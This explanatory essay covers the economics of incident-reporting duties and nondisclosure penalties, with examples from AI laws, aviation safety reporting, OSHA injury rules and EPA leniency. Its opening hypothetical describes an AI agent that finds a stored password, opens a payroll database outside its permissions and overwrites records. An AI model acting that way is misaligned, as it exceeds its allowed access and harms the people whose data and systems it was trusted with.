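# How penalties for nondisclosure shape what organizations reveal about AI

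## The choice a reporting duty creates

A reporting duty is a legal or contractual obligation to tell a regulator, investors or the public about an event or a practice. Airlines, banks and employers have had such duties for decades, but duties aimed at AI are newer. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models above a computing threshold set in the law, to report "critical safety incidents." The European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to report "serious incidents." Some rules also cover ordinary uses of AI, so an employer may have to disclose that software helped screen job applicants.

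Legislators usually back these duties with a nondisclosure penalty, a sanction for failing to report that is separate from any sanction for the event itself. Such penalties may not produce honest reports, because an organization that fears one can respond in several other ways, some of which leave the regulator knowing less than before.

### One incident and the ways to respond

In a hypothetical case, a software company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to reconcile invoices for a chain of clinics. One night the agent finds a stored password, uses it to open a payroll database outside its permissions, and overwrites about 300 records. An engineer notices in the morning and restores them from a backup. Nobody misses a paycheck, and the clinics never find out. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The law in this example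 requires a report whenever an AI system gains unauthorized access and creates a serious risk of harm. That condition is the rule's trigger, the part that makes an event or a use reportable.

The company can send the regulator an honest report explaining what the agent did, how it got the password and what the engineers have changed since. Or it can send that report together with 400 others, one for every time since spring that the agent tried to open a file and failed. The second option is defensive over-reporting, which means filing reports of little or no value to guard against punishment for an omission. It makes the important report harder for the regulator to find.

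Avoidance means escaping the duty altogether, which a company can do in three ways. It can stop looking for incidents, for instance by no longer reviewing the agent's access logs, so that no engineer notices the next one. It can stop using the tool that the rule tracks and move the invoices to a program outside the legal definition of AI. Or it can interpret the reporting trigger so that it does not apply, arguing that the risk was never serious because the records came back within hours, or that the access was authorized because the password worked. Plain concealment, where the company knows that it must report but keeps quiet, is closely related to this third form, because a company that hides an event will want such an argument ready in case the event comes out.

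Avoidance can be good for the public. If the agent was dangerous and the company went back to a predictable script, the rule did some good, even though the count of reports won't show it.

Companies can avoid incident reporting and use reporting in different ways. A company may not know that an incident has happened, and it can take steps to learn less about incidents. But it usually knows that it bought a hiring tool, so to avoid a duty to report the use of such tools, it has to stop using the tool or argue that it is a different kind of tool.

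A penalty for silence also differs from a penalty for the event. If the law fines the company $500,000 for the intrusion into the payroll database, that fine discourages carelessness but also makes an honest report more expensive. The two penalties can work against each other, as a little algebra shows.

### The arithmetic of silence

Let *C* be the cost of revealing: everything a report brings on the organization that makes it, including sanctions for the event, lawsuits, lost business and paperwork. Let *q* be the detection probability, the chance that an unreported event comes to light by another route, and let *F* be the nondisclosure penalty. A company that reports pays *C*. A company that stays silent pays nothing if the event never comes out and *C* + *F* if it does, which is *q*(*C* + *F*) on average. So a company that only minimizes cost reports when

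*C* ≤ *q*(*C* + *F*), or equivalently *F* ≥ *C*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

Suppose *F* is $1 million, the maximum under California's frontier AI law, and *q* is 10%. The company then reports only if revealing the event costs it at most about $111,000. An event that costs $2 million to reveal would need a penalty of $18 million. The detection probability does most of the work here:

| Detection probability | Highest cost of revealing at which a $1 million penalty still brings a report | Penalty needed when revealing costs $2 million |
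|---|---|---|
| 1% | about $10,000 | $198 million |
| 10% | about $111,000 | $18 million |
| 25% | about $333,000 | $6 million |
| 50% | $1 million | $2 million |
| 80% | $4 million | $500,000 |

Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, derive a threshold of the same form for a drug company that holds the results of an unfavorable clinical trial. Their minimum fine is the profit from concealing the trial, multiplied by (1 − *q*)/*q*. They note that detection can come from lawsuits, whistleblowers, activists and journalists as well as government inspectors. As *q*, the probability of detection, approaches zero, the required penalty grows without limit. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) contains the same limit for an operator that insures one AI model and then runs a different one, where no finite penalty deters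 a profitable misreport that the insurer cannot detect.

A near miss like the payroll incident is probably close to the top row of the table. Nobody was hurt, so nobody has a reason to complain or sue, and only people who work for the company know about it.

A company deciding whether to disclose weighs the penalty it expects, which may be a small fraction of the one in the statute. US law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day on sponsors who fail to publish clinical trial results, but the AllTrials campaign, in a passage that Dahm and colleagues quote, complained that the Food and Drug Administration rarely used its power to fine.

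On the other side of the inequality, *C* can be large even when the event was minor, because a future plaintiff can use a written account of what went wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, describes organizations hiding forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and says this already happens in cyber insurance. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on incident reports for AI agents, says that fear of exposing intellectual property can also lead to under-reporting.

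The $500,000 fine for the intrusion is also part of *C*. At a detection probability of 10%, each extra dollar of *C* requires nine more dollars of *F*, so legislators who add that fine would have to raise the nondisclosure penalty by $4.5 million to keep the company's incentive to report unchanged. They can also lower *C*. One way is leniency, a reduced sanction for an organization that reports its own violation, and economists have built models of self-reporting around it. Another is a safe harbor, a rule that protects a reporter who meets set conditions from a named legal consequence, which removes one part of *C*.

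### Doubtful events

So far the company knows that the event is reportable. Often it will not be sure. Let *s* be the probability that a regulator or court would call the event reportable, and take a trivial event, one of those 400 failed attempts to open a file, where the only cost of reporting is a filing cost *k*. Silence now carries an expected penalty of *sqF*, and the company files when

*k* < *sqF*.

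With *k* at $5,000, *q* at 10% and *F* at $1 million, the company reports any event that has more than a 5% chance of being reportable. Nineteen out of twenty reports near that margin will concern events that the law was never meant to cover. Yet the same penalty was far too small to make the company disclose the $2 million event. The penalty can therefore produce many trivial reports while leaving the costly events hidden. Economists have also modelled this kind of over-reporting by banks.

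A penalty of $18 million, enough to make the company report the costly event, also leads it to file anything with more than about a 0.3% chance of being reportable. A vague trigger worsens both over-reporting and the withholding of costly events. Doubt about whether a costly event is reportable lowers the expected penalty for withholding it, so the company reports only if *C* ≤ *sqF*/(1 − *q*). If its lawyers put the odds that the event is reportable at 50%, the highest reporting cost it will accept under a $1 million penalty falls from about $111,000 to about $56,000.

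### Deciding whether to look

Before the engineer read the logs, the company decided whether anyone would read them. If the duty covers only events the company knows about, the penalty for nondisclosure affects that decision too.

In the earlier example, an event costs the company $2 million if it becomes public, and an unreported event has a 10% chance of being detected. A company that never looked has nothing to report. It bears the $2 million if the event comes out anyway but pays no penalty for silence, so its average cost is $200,000. A company that looked and found the event can report it for $2 million or hide it. With a $1 million penalty, hiding costs $300,000 on average, so the company hides the event, and knowing about it has cost an extra $100,000. With an $18 million penalty, reporting and hiding both cost $2 million, so the company may as well report. But not looking still costs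 $200,000, so knowing costs an extra $1.8 million. Unless the company expects to save more than that by catching problems early, it is better off not reading its logs.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) proves a general version of this for firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm can publish good results and withhold bad ones. A duty to disclose removes that option, so the information is worth less to the firm and fewer firms pay for it. Consumers learn more of what firms know, but the firms themselves find out less. Either regime can be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which.

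In a model by Dahm and colleagues, stricter enforcement reduces concealment but also discourages firms from running trials at all. This conflicts with Gary Becker's standard result in the economics of law enforcement, that the cheapest policy combines the highest possible fine with few inspections. In their model, the highest possible fine may be the wrong one, even though it saves money on inspectors. In one of their examples, society does best when some information stays hidden.

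Less searching is not always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that can raise the value of a thing from mere foreknowledge, and finds that voluntary disclosure gives people too strong an incentive to gather information. Knowing that an agent can find stored passwords is surely of the useful kind, since the company can then fix the fault. The law can also require companies to look, but regulators have to know what to ask for. Polinsky and Shavell mention US rules that required mattress makers to test how their products withstood a flame for 30 minutes, but did not require longer tests or tests of whether the smoke was toxic.

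When organizations must report their use of an AI tool, they decide whether to adopt it before they decide whether to disclose it. An employer who expects a hiring tool to save $30,000 a year and its disclosure to cost $50,000 in complaints and legal advice will not adopt it. No penalty for nondisclosure changes that decision, because an employer who doesn't use the tool has nothing to report.

### When silence counts as bad news

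An old argument holds that disclosure duties and penalties should be unnecessary. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold between zero and 100. The seller cannot lie but may say nothing. A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by announcing "at least three". For the same reason, a seller who announces "at least six" must have exactly six. Every seller whose box isn't empty therefore speaks up, a result economists call unraveling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hold back data but not falsify it, in which the buyer does best to be extremely skeptical and the salesman does best to respond by disclosing everything.

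If the argument held for AI companies, customers would treat a developer without published incident reports as the most dangerous on the market, and developers would publish them without any legal duty. The argument depends on two conditions that are often missing.

One is that disclosure costs little. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarizes the literature as finding that disclosure costs lead everyone below some threshold of quality to stay quiet. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a cost has this effect only if it is large enough to outweigh what the discloser would gain.

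The other condition, that outsiders know the silent party has something to tell, matters more for incidents. Milgrom acknowledged that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he left the case where nobody can verify it to others. Ronald Dye worked out that case in 1985. *With a Grain of Salt* (2023) restates the result that informed managers can pretend to be uninformed, and that the more likely they are to be informed, the less they withhold.

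Grossman's apple example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose every number of apples is equally likely and only half of sellers have counted theirs. A silent seller may not know the number, so buyers can no longer assume the box is empty. Buyers then pay for about 41 apples when a seller says nothing, and every seller who has counted fewer than that stays silent. If 90% of sellers have counted, the cutoff drops to about 24. It reaches zero only when buyers are certain that every seller has counted.

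An AI company that has filed no incident reports may have had no incidents, may have missed some, or may be hiding some. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so firms that know bad news can "ride on the coattails" of firms that know nothing, as Polinsky and Shavell put it.

Compulsory disclosure can make a company's silence look better. If people believe that companies obey the law, they assume that a company that reports nothing has nothing to report. Dahm and colleagues call a related mechanism the confidence effect: the better a regulator is at finding hidden problems, the more reassuring it is when the regulator finds none, and the more a company gains by successfully hiding one. *No news is good news* (2016) describes a similar effect for company managers. Because managers face lawsuits for withholding bad news, investors come to read their silence as a good sign.

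*Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must pay damages to the buyer if an investigator finds that the seller hid an estimate of an asset's value. Surprisingly, the seller discloses less often when the damages or the chance of discovery increases. Dye (2015), in a draft of the same paper, explains that buyers pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing, because the purchase now comes with a claim to compensation, and the higher price makes silence more attractive. This depends on the damages going to the buyers in proportion to what they overpaid, and on the expected damages staying below the overpayment. A fixed fine paid to a government does not raise the price in this way. The result therefore applies more to private lawsuits than to the penalties in AI reporting laws, where the simple inequality is the better guide.

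### What the arithmetic leaves out

The inequality describes a company that cares only about expected cost. Some people report because the law requires it or because they think others should know about a danger, and they would file the payroll report even if *q* were zero.

The model includes only part of the effect on reputation. *C* includes customers lost because of the report, but the calculation counts the same damage from an event whether the company or a journalist reveals it. A company that hid an incident may suffer much more when it comes out than one that reported it promptly. That difference works like an addition to *F* that no legislator controls. A record of candid reports may also earn trust that helps the company years later, which a one-time calculation leaves out.

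People within a company may also disagree about whether to report. The engineer who restored the payroll records may want the incident on file, while the lawyers want nothing in writing and the manager who bought the agent wants the incident forgotten. The engineer may tell the regulator, which raises *q*, and laws that protect whistleblowers make this more likely. But an engineer who expects blame for leaving the password where the agent could find it may restore the records and tell nobody, in which case management never gets to decide whether to report.

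## Safety reports in aviation and in workplaces

A pilot who drifts 300 feet from an assigned altitude and corrects the mistake within a minute may be the only person who knows about it. A fine for silence then has almost no deterrent effect, because the chance of detection is close to zero. Aviation regulators in the United States and Denmark responded by protecting people who report. The US workplace safety regulator has relied more on fines, and employers may be omitting half of the severe injuries they are legally required to report.

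### How the US system protects a pilot

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. *Learning from Incidents* (Henning Christensen, 2007) traces the first American reporting system to that crash. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can suspend them, set up a voluntary program in April 1975. Four months later, it brought in NASA, which can't ground anyone, to receive the reports instead. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that a third party could guarantee anonymity, and people would then report more.

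A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant fills in a form, on paper or online, that includes a strip for their name and contact details. NASA staff first check whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If it does, they pass it to the responsible agencies, including the FAA, with the name attached. If it doesn't, they can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions, then they time-stamp it and return it without keeping a copy. They also delete anything else that could identify the reporter or other people involved before sending any urgent warnings to the FAA. Except for reports of crimes and accidents, the FAA may not use any of this material to punish anyone. The FAA says that confidentiality has never failed under NASA's management.

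The FAA may learn about the event from someone else. It can still investigate and record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the license if four conditions hold. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot lacks the necessary skill or qualifications. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. Finally, the pilot must prove, with the returned strip, that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

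This changes the arithmetic of silence. Let *E* be what a fine or suspension would cost the pilot, and let *k* be the cost of filing, as before. A report that meets the conditions costs *k*. Silence costs *qE* on average, so the pilot files when

*k* < *qE*.

If a suspension would cost a pilot $10,000 in lost pay and the FAA has a 5% chance of finding out, silence costs $500 on average. That is much more than the half hour spent on a form is worth, so the pilot has a reason to report even if no law punishes silence. In the payroll example, a fine for the event made an honest report more expensive, but here the threat of a penalty encourages reporting because a pilot who reports can escape it. This incentive fades as *q* approaches zero. A pilot who is sure that nobody noticed gains nothing from the waiver and needs another reason to report.

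According to AOPA, the American pilots' association, pilots often file reports to qualify for the waiver. The lawyer Talbot Martin advises them to file even about events more than 10 days old, because a pilot who never files cannot benefit. Plane & Pilot's *The NASA Report* puts the number of reports NASA receives each year in the tens of thousands. So some of these reports are a kind of legal insurance. They may still be useful, since a slip that worried a pilot enough to file is often the kind of near miss that safety analysts want. But the number of reports doesn't measure how often pilots make mistakes, or how many pilots don't report the ones that nobody saw.

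### Denmark's law of 2001

Denmark went further and made reporting compulsory. Danish pilots already sent reports in the 1990s, some required and some voluntary. In autumn 1997 journalists used the freedom of information law to obtain reports from one Danish airline. Pilots at Danish airlines filed 356 reports in 1996, 205 in 1997, 179 in 1998 and 139 in 1999, according to the notes to Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om luftfart* (2000), the bill that the transport minister, Jacob Buksti, put to the Danish parliament. The aviation authority blamed the fall entirely on fear of publicity.

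The dates don't quite fit that explanation. The journalists had obtained nothing by the end of August 1997. At the 1996 pace, pilots would have filed about 237 reports by then, but they filed only 205 in the whole year. Reporting must have already begun to fall for some other reason, though publicity may well explain why it kept falling for two more years.

*Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, says that fear of sanctions kept Danish air traffic controllers from reporting losses of separation, especially when they were partly at fault. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. In 2000 the chairman of the controllers' association described the problem on prime-time television, and a parliamentary committee asked the association to explain its case.

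Buksti's notes conclude that punishing silence would not be enough, because usually only the person involved knows about such an event and anyone else is very unlikely to report it. This is the low-*q* case from the arithmetic of silence. Without confidentiality, the authority expected to hear only about events that other witnesses were likely to report anyway.

Parliament adopted the law in May 2001, unanimously according to Christensen, and the reporting system started that August. Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om luftfart* (2001), the adopted text, combines three elements:

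- **A duty.** The minister can require pilots, controllers, aviation companies, their employees and aircraft owners to report irregularities that matter for flight safety but did not cause an accident or a serious incident. (Separate rules already covered those.) Anyone who breaks the reporting rules faces a fine or up to four months in prison.
- **Immunity.** Someone who reports an event under the rules cannot receive a punishment under aviation law for the violation that the report describes.
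- **Secrecy.** Officials who leak a report commit a crime, and journalists can no longer obtain reports through freedom of information requests. The authority must publish its own reports on what it learns.

The immunity covers only people who report for themselves. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake and the controller stays silent, the controller can be punished for both the mistake and the silence. If both report it in time, both are immune, whoever files first. Immunity also avoids a conflict with the European Court of Human Rights, which, according to the notes, limits a government's power to make people incriminate themselves and then punish them for what they disclosed.

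Reporters have 72 hours to file a report. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or the effects of alcohol and drugs. If a report raises doubts about a controller's competence, the employer can retrain the controller or take them off duty, but not as a punishment. At Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, reports go into a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open.

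Protecting reporters makes a small penalty more effective. If immunity and secrecy reduce the cost of revealing an event to roughly the time it takes to fill in a form, say $100, a $10,000 penalty is just about enough to make reporting worthwhile even when the chance of detection is 1%. If revealing the same event cost the reporter $20,000, the penalty would have to be nearly $2 million.

### Counting the Danish reports

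Most descriptions of the law draw on an account by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by GAIN, a network of airlines, regulators and unions, cites him for an increase from 15 reports in the year before the law to 980 in its first year. The two figures cover different kinds of events. In *Drawing the Line*, a paper for the Dutch parliament, the Leiden psychologist Patrick Hudson explains from Nørbjerg's account that before the law controllers reported only losses of separation, about 15 a year. Two years after the law took effect, they were reporting 40 to 50 of these a year. The 980 reports cover all kinds of events, and the new rules also listed runway incursions, departures from clearances, and failures of radio, radar and data systems. Reports of losses of separation therefore roughly tripled, while most of the jump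 to 980 came from the wider range of reportable events.

National figures also rose, but the baseline is unclear. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for the UN's aviation agency, gives an increase of more than 75% in flight reports and a 2002 total of 3,617 reports of all kinds, about 69% of them flight reports. A 75% rise to roughly 2,500 flight reports implies an earlier number of about 1,400 a year. That is ten times the 139 pilot reports in the minister's notes for 1999, so the two counts evidently cover different groups of reports. The increase lasted. By March 2007 the authority had received 20,722 reports, about 308 a month, according to Christensen.

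Other changes accompanied immunity and secrecy. The authority replaced more than 20 reporting forms with four. Naviair briefed its controllers at length, let them report electronically, set up a department of six investigators and recording specialists, and told each reporter what the investigation had found. Any of these steps could have increased reporting without a promise of immunity.

One small series shows how hard it is to judge safety from such counts. In autumn 2002 the authority ran a campaign about runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway when it shouldn't. Reported incursions in Danish private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9 over the next three years. The campaign probably taught private pilots to recognize and report incursions, and it is unlikely to have made runways more dangerous. Christensen attributes the later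 fall to improved safety, which is plausible, but the numbers would also have fallen if pilots had lost interest in reporting.

### Prosecution in the Netherlands and protection in the EU

A Dutch case suggests that prosecution can discourage people from reporting incidents even when the court imposes no punishment. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. They stopped in time. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and a court found that they bore some blame but did not punish them. Julian Moxon of *Flight International* reported that controllers' incident reports then fell by half, and the head of the Dutch air traffic control service said that the service was still suffering because of the case. The fall was large, but the service had an interest in blaming the prosecutors, and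 there was no control group.

New Zealand's aviation regulator decided not to pursue people who report honest mistakes, but carelessness remained an offense under the aviation statute. GAIN reports that the regulator believed many people therefore hesitate to report. A pilot may trust the current officials but doubt that their successors will keep the policy.

The European Union also adopted legal protection for reporting, though it was weaker than Denmark's. A 2003 directive required every member state to run a mandatory reporting system. Under the directive, as Hudson quotes it, governments had to refrain from proceedings over inadvertent violations that they learned of "only because they have been reported", except in cases of gross negligence. This protection applied "without prejudice" to criminal law, so it did not clearly rule out a prosecution like the Dutch one.

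EU Regulation 376/2014 replaced the directive and added voluntary reports. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and certain other staff must report listed events that may pose a significant risk, normally within 72 hours, and anyone in aviation can report other hazards voluntarily. The same protection covers both kinds of report, so a pilot who misjudges whether an event is on the list is still protected. The regulation also forbids employers to retaliate, except in cases of willful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. aviationreporting.eu's *The law protects you!* (2024), a leaflet for air traffic controllers, states that the law also protects anyone mentioned in a report. Organizations handle both kinds of report together. The Danish Civil Aviation and Railway Authority's *Reporting of occurrence*, for example, invites each organization to appoint one person to manage all its mandatory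 and voluntary reports.

The regulation keeps the words "only because", which affect the incentive to report. The basic EU rule removes one reason for silence, since a report will not start a case, but it gives the reporter little protection if the case begins with another witness. An American pilot with a NASA strip avoids the penalty even if the FAA hears about the violation from somebody else, and so does a Danish controller who has reported an event that a pilot also reports. Member states may offer more protection than the basic rule, and Denmark has kept its own immunity. A 2020 bill in the Danish parliament rewrote that immunity to fit the EU rules and limited it to simple negligence.

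### Severe injuries at work

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used to require employers to report hospitalizations only if an accident put three or more workers in the hospital. Since January 2015, employers have had to report every work-related hospital admission, amputation and loss of an eye within 24 hours. They must report deaths within eight hours. OSHA hoped that its contact with employers after a severe injury would lead them to fix hazards before someone died.

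Employers reported 4,185 deaths and 23,282 severe injuries between January 2015 and April 2017, according to a 2018 audit of the program by the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury*. But David Michaels, who ran OSHA when the rule took effect, estimated in March 2016 that employers were not reporting perhaps 50% or more of severe injuries. He based this partly on claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. Some small and medium-sized firms didn't know about the rule, while others knew about it but thought they would lose little by not reporting.

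In the most concrete check, Massachusetts's health department took 120 serious amputations from compensation records and looked for them among the reports to OSHA. Employers had reported 38, or 32%. Results elsewhere vary. Of the nine states that answered the auditors' survey, two had used compensation claims to estimate the share of injuries that employers failed to report. One put it at less than 25% and the other at about 50%.

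Employers who thought they would pay little for not reporting a severe injury had reason to think so. The basic fine was $1,000 until March 2016, when OSHA raised it to $5,000, with discretion to go up to $7,000. At a detection probability of 10%, a $1,000 fine makes reporting worthwhile only if the report costs the employer less than about $111. A $5,000 fine raises that limit to about $556. A report can easily cost more, since OSHA inspected the workplace after about 38% of reports, and inspectors may find other violations.

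OSHA issued 1,865 citations for late reporting in the first 28 months, with initial penalties of about $5.2 million, or roughly $2,800 each. But it did not always penalize late reports. Auditors looked at 21 deaths and injuries that employers had reported between 2 and 47 days after the event. In 17 of these cases, OSHA should have imposed a penalty but did not.

The inspector general recommended that OSHA cite every late reporter. This would give employers a stronger reason to meet the deadline, but it could discourage those who have already missed it from reporting at all. An employer that reported on the third day would certainly be fined, while one that never reported would be fined only if OSHA found out. OSHA could avoid this problem by fining late reporters much less than employers it catches not reporting. According to National Law Review's *OIG Continues Criticism of OSHA's Severe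 Reporting Initiative* (2018), OSHA responded to the recommendation by arguing that reporting was the employer's responsibility, not the agency's.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the fivefold increase in the fine helped. Michaels published his estimate 13 days after the increase, so it describes employers who faced the old $1,000 fine. The auditors repeated his 50% figure for the period up to April 2017 without making a new national estimate.

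Managers may also never hear about some injuries. Between 2009 and 2012, OSHA checked the injury logs that employers must keep and found violations at nearly half of the workplaces it inspected. In interviews, employees said injuries went unrecorded mainly because of fear of reprisal and company disciplinary programs. A firm that disciplines workers who get hurt will learn about fewer injuries, whether or not it intends to, though an amputation is harder to hide than a strained back.

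### How much of the difference is due to protection

Aviation safety reports in Denmark rose after the law protected the people who filed them, while American employers facing mainly fines left out many workplace injuries. The two systems differ in almost every other way, so protection may not explain the whole difference.

| | Danish aviation law | US severe-injury rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Mostly individual pilots and controllers | Employers |
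| Reportable events | Irregularities without an accident | Deaths, hospital admissions, amputations, lost eyes |
| Penalty for silence | Fine or up to four months in prison | $1,000, later $5,000 |
| Protection for the reporter | Immunity and secrecy | No immunity for the hazard behind the injury |
| Independent record of the same events | Seldom | Compensation claims, where OSHA can get them |

The results are not comparable either. Massachusetts officials could calculate the share of amputations that employers reported because they had a second list of cases. Nobody has published such a list for losses of separation over Denmark, so the 40 to 50 that controllers now report each year might be nearly all of them or one in ten. OSHA's injury data, with half the cases missing, could be more complete than the Danish reports. Radar recordings might show how many losses of separation go unreported.

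A pilot or controller who reports their own mistake fears losing a license, getting a criminal record, or having colleagues read about it in the newspaper. Immunity and secrecy remove most of these fears for the only person who knows what happened. An employer reporting an amputation worries about inspections, lawsuits and insurance premiums, and a promise from OSHA could remove only the worry about inspections. The injured worker also knows what happened, whether or not the employer reports it.

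Neither the NASA waiver nor the Danish immunity applies to accidents, so these systems provide little evidence about how to get reports of serious harm. The regulator hardly needs a report after a plane crash, because there is wreckage, a flight recorder and usually news coverage. An amputation also leaves plenty of evidence, but it sits in the files of hospitals and insurers. OSHA could detect more unreported amputations by obtaining those files, without shielding anyone from penalties. Because OSHA combined a low fine with patchy enforcement, its record shows that a weak penalty works badly, and a strong one might do better.

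The case for protection therefore rests on comparisons within aviation. Before the law changed, Danish controllers said fear of sanctions kept them from reporting, and their reports of one kind of event tripled afterward. Their terms of employment already required them to report incidents, so a duty alone had not been enough. In the Netherlands, reports halved after a prosecution. NASA receives tens of thousands of reports a year with no penalty for silence. Protection probably explains a good part of the Danish tripling, though the new criminal penalty, the simpler forms and Naviair's briefings arrived at the same time, and their effects can't be separated using the published figures. Protection explains much less of the jump from 15 reports to 980.

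People also report readily when they have little to fear from reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. A pilot who hits a goose has seldom done anything wrong, and mechanics can find the dent anyway. The database also draws on at least ten separate sources, so it rarely misses a collision because one person didn't report it.

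## Leniency for companies that report their own violations

The FAA usually gives up little when it waives a fine for a pilot who reports a mistake to NASA, because it would probably never have heard about the mistake otherwise. Environmental and antitrust agencies also offer leniency to companies that report their own violations. Economists have worked out how much of the penalty an agency should waive, and there is some evidence about which companies accept the offer and what they confess.

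### Paying the expected fine

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) proposed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that a violator who confesses should pay what violators who don't confess pay on average. Imagine 1,000 factories that could each save money by dumping a chemical into a river. The fine is $1 million, and inspectors visit a random tenth of the factories. Dumping therefore costs a factory an average of $100,000 in fines, and a factory dumps only if it saves more than that. Suppose 200 factories do.

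The regulator now offers to fine any factory that confesses $100,000 and not inspect it. A factory that dumps and stays silent has a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine, so its expected fine is also $100,000. The same 200 factories therefore still dump, but they lose nothing by confessing, and they would come out ahead if the fine for confessing were even a dollar lower. Without confessions, the regulator inspects 100 factories at $20,000 each, for a total of $2 million. With them, it inspects only a tenth of the other 800 and spends $1.6 million. It collects $20 million in fines either way, from 20 factories paying $1 million each or from 200 paying $100,000 each. Companies that dislike risk also gain, because they pay a known amount instead of risking a much larger fine. If the harm is still spreading, as with a toxic spill, an early confession also gives the authorities a chance to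 limit it.

In general, if the sanction for the violation is *E* and the detection probability is *q*, the penalty for confessing should be *qE*. The discount is (1 − *q*)*E*, or 90% in this example. It should shrink as investigators gather evidence, because *q* rises. If the regulator charged only $20,000 for a confession, any factory that saved more than $20,000 by dumping could dump, confess and still profit. Environmental groups make this objection to the more generous American state laws, which they regard as a free pass for polluters, according to *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*.

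Confessions also cost money to process. The regulator in the example used to collect 20 fines and now collects 200. If each fine costs more than about $2,200 to collect, the 180 extra fines cost more than the $400,000 saved on inspections. For some offenses, confessions save nothing on inspections. Police watching a road for speeding, for example, have to be there however many drivers confess.

Kaplow and Shavell gave three reasons why some violators still don't report themselves. The discount may be too small, which they thought was common in practice. Violators may underestimate the risk or not know that they broke a rule. Or they may know that they are unusually hard to catch. A factory that dumps through a buried pipe and thinks it has a 2% chance of being caught expects to pay $20,000, so it won't report itself and pay $100,000. Any single reduced fine will therefore attract violators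 who are likely to be caught but not those who hide well.

### When an audit raises the risk of a fine

Companies in that model know about their own violations, but real companies often have to look for them, which takes a lot of work at some plants. Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at four Texas facilities. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how the brewer Coors reviewed its operations in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors told the state, which then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have found by itself.

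In the payroll example, the nondisclosure penalty gave the company a reason not to read its logs. Pfaff and Sanchirico show that companies can have a reason not to audit themselves even when no law punishes silence, because an audit leaves behind documents that a court can demand and employees who know about the problem. In one of their examples, the regulator detects a violation 30% of the time if the company has audited itself and 15% of the time if it hasn't.

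With those odds and a fine of $3 million, a company that has audited expects to pay $900,000 if it leaves a leak alone. If the leak does $900,000 of harm, the company will therefore make any repair that costs less than the harm. But a company that has not audited expects to pay only $450,000. If the repair costs $600,000, it is better off staying ignorant, although finding and fixing the leak would save society $300,000, less the cost of the audit. If the repair costs $1.2 million, it is not worth making because it costs more than the harm, and an audit would only double the company's expected fine.

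The regulator could remove the problem by fining companies $6 million if they never looked and $3 million if they did, because both would then expect to pay $900,000. But the regulator seldom knows who looked. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest using internal documents as a clue. In their example, regulators find a revealing document in 70% of the cases they detect at companies that audit, and in 20% of those at companies that don't. If the fine is one and a third times the harm when they find such a document, and eight times the harm when they don't, the expected fine equals the harm for both groups. (The paper's text has "one-third" for the lower fine, but the sums only work with one and one-third.) An incriminating memo normally makes matters worse for a company because it proves that managers knew, but under this scheme it would lower the fine.

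The regulator can also use disclosure itself as the clue, setting the fine at $6 million for companies that stay silent and $900,000 for those that report. An auditing company that hides the leak now expects to pay $1.8 million, so it reports, and the audit no longer raises its expected fine. This solution depends on complete reports. Pfaff and Sanchirico worried that companies would confess their smaller violations, hoping the regulator would then leave the serious ones alone.

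### What companies confess to the EPA

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered leniency of this kind since December 1995. Its Audit Policy divides a fine into a "gravity" part, which reflects the seriousness of the violation, and an "economic benefit" part, which takes back what the company gained by it. The EPA waives the whole gravity part if the company finds the violation through systematic audits, discloses it within 21 days (originally 10), corrects it within 60 days, acts to prevent a recurrence and cooperates. If the company finds the violation in some other way but meets the remaining conditions, the EPA reduces the gravity part by 75%. Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm do not qualify, and every company still owes the economic benefit part.

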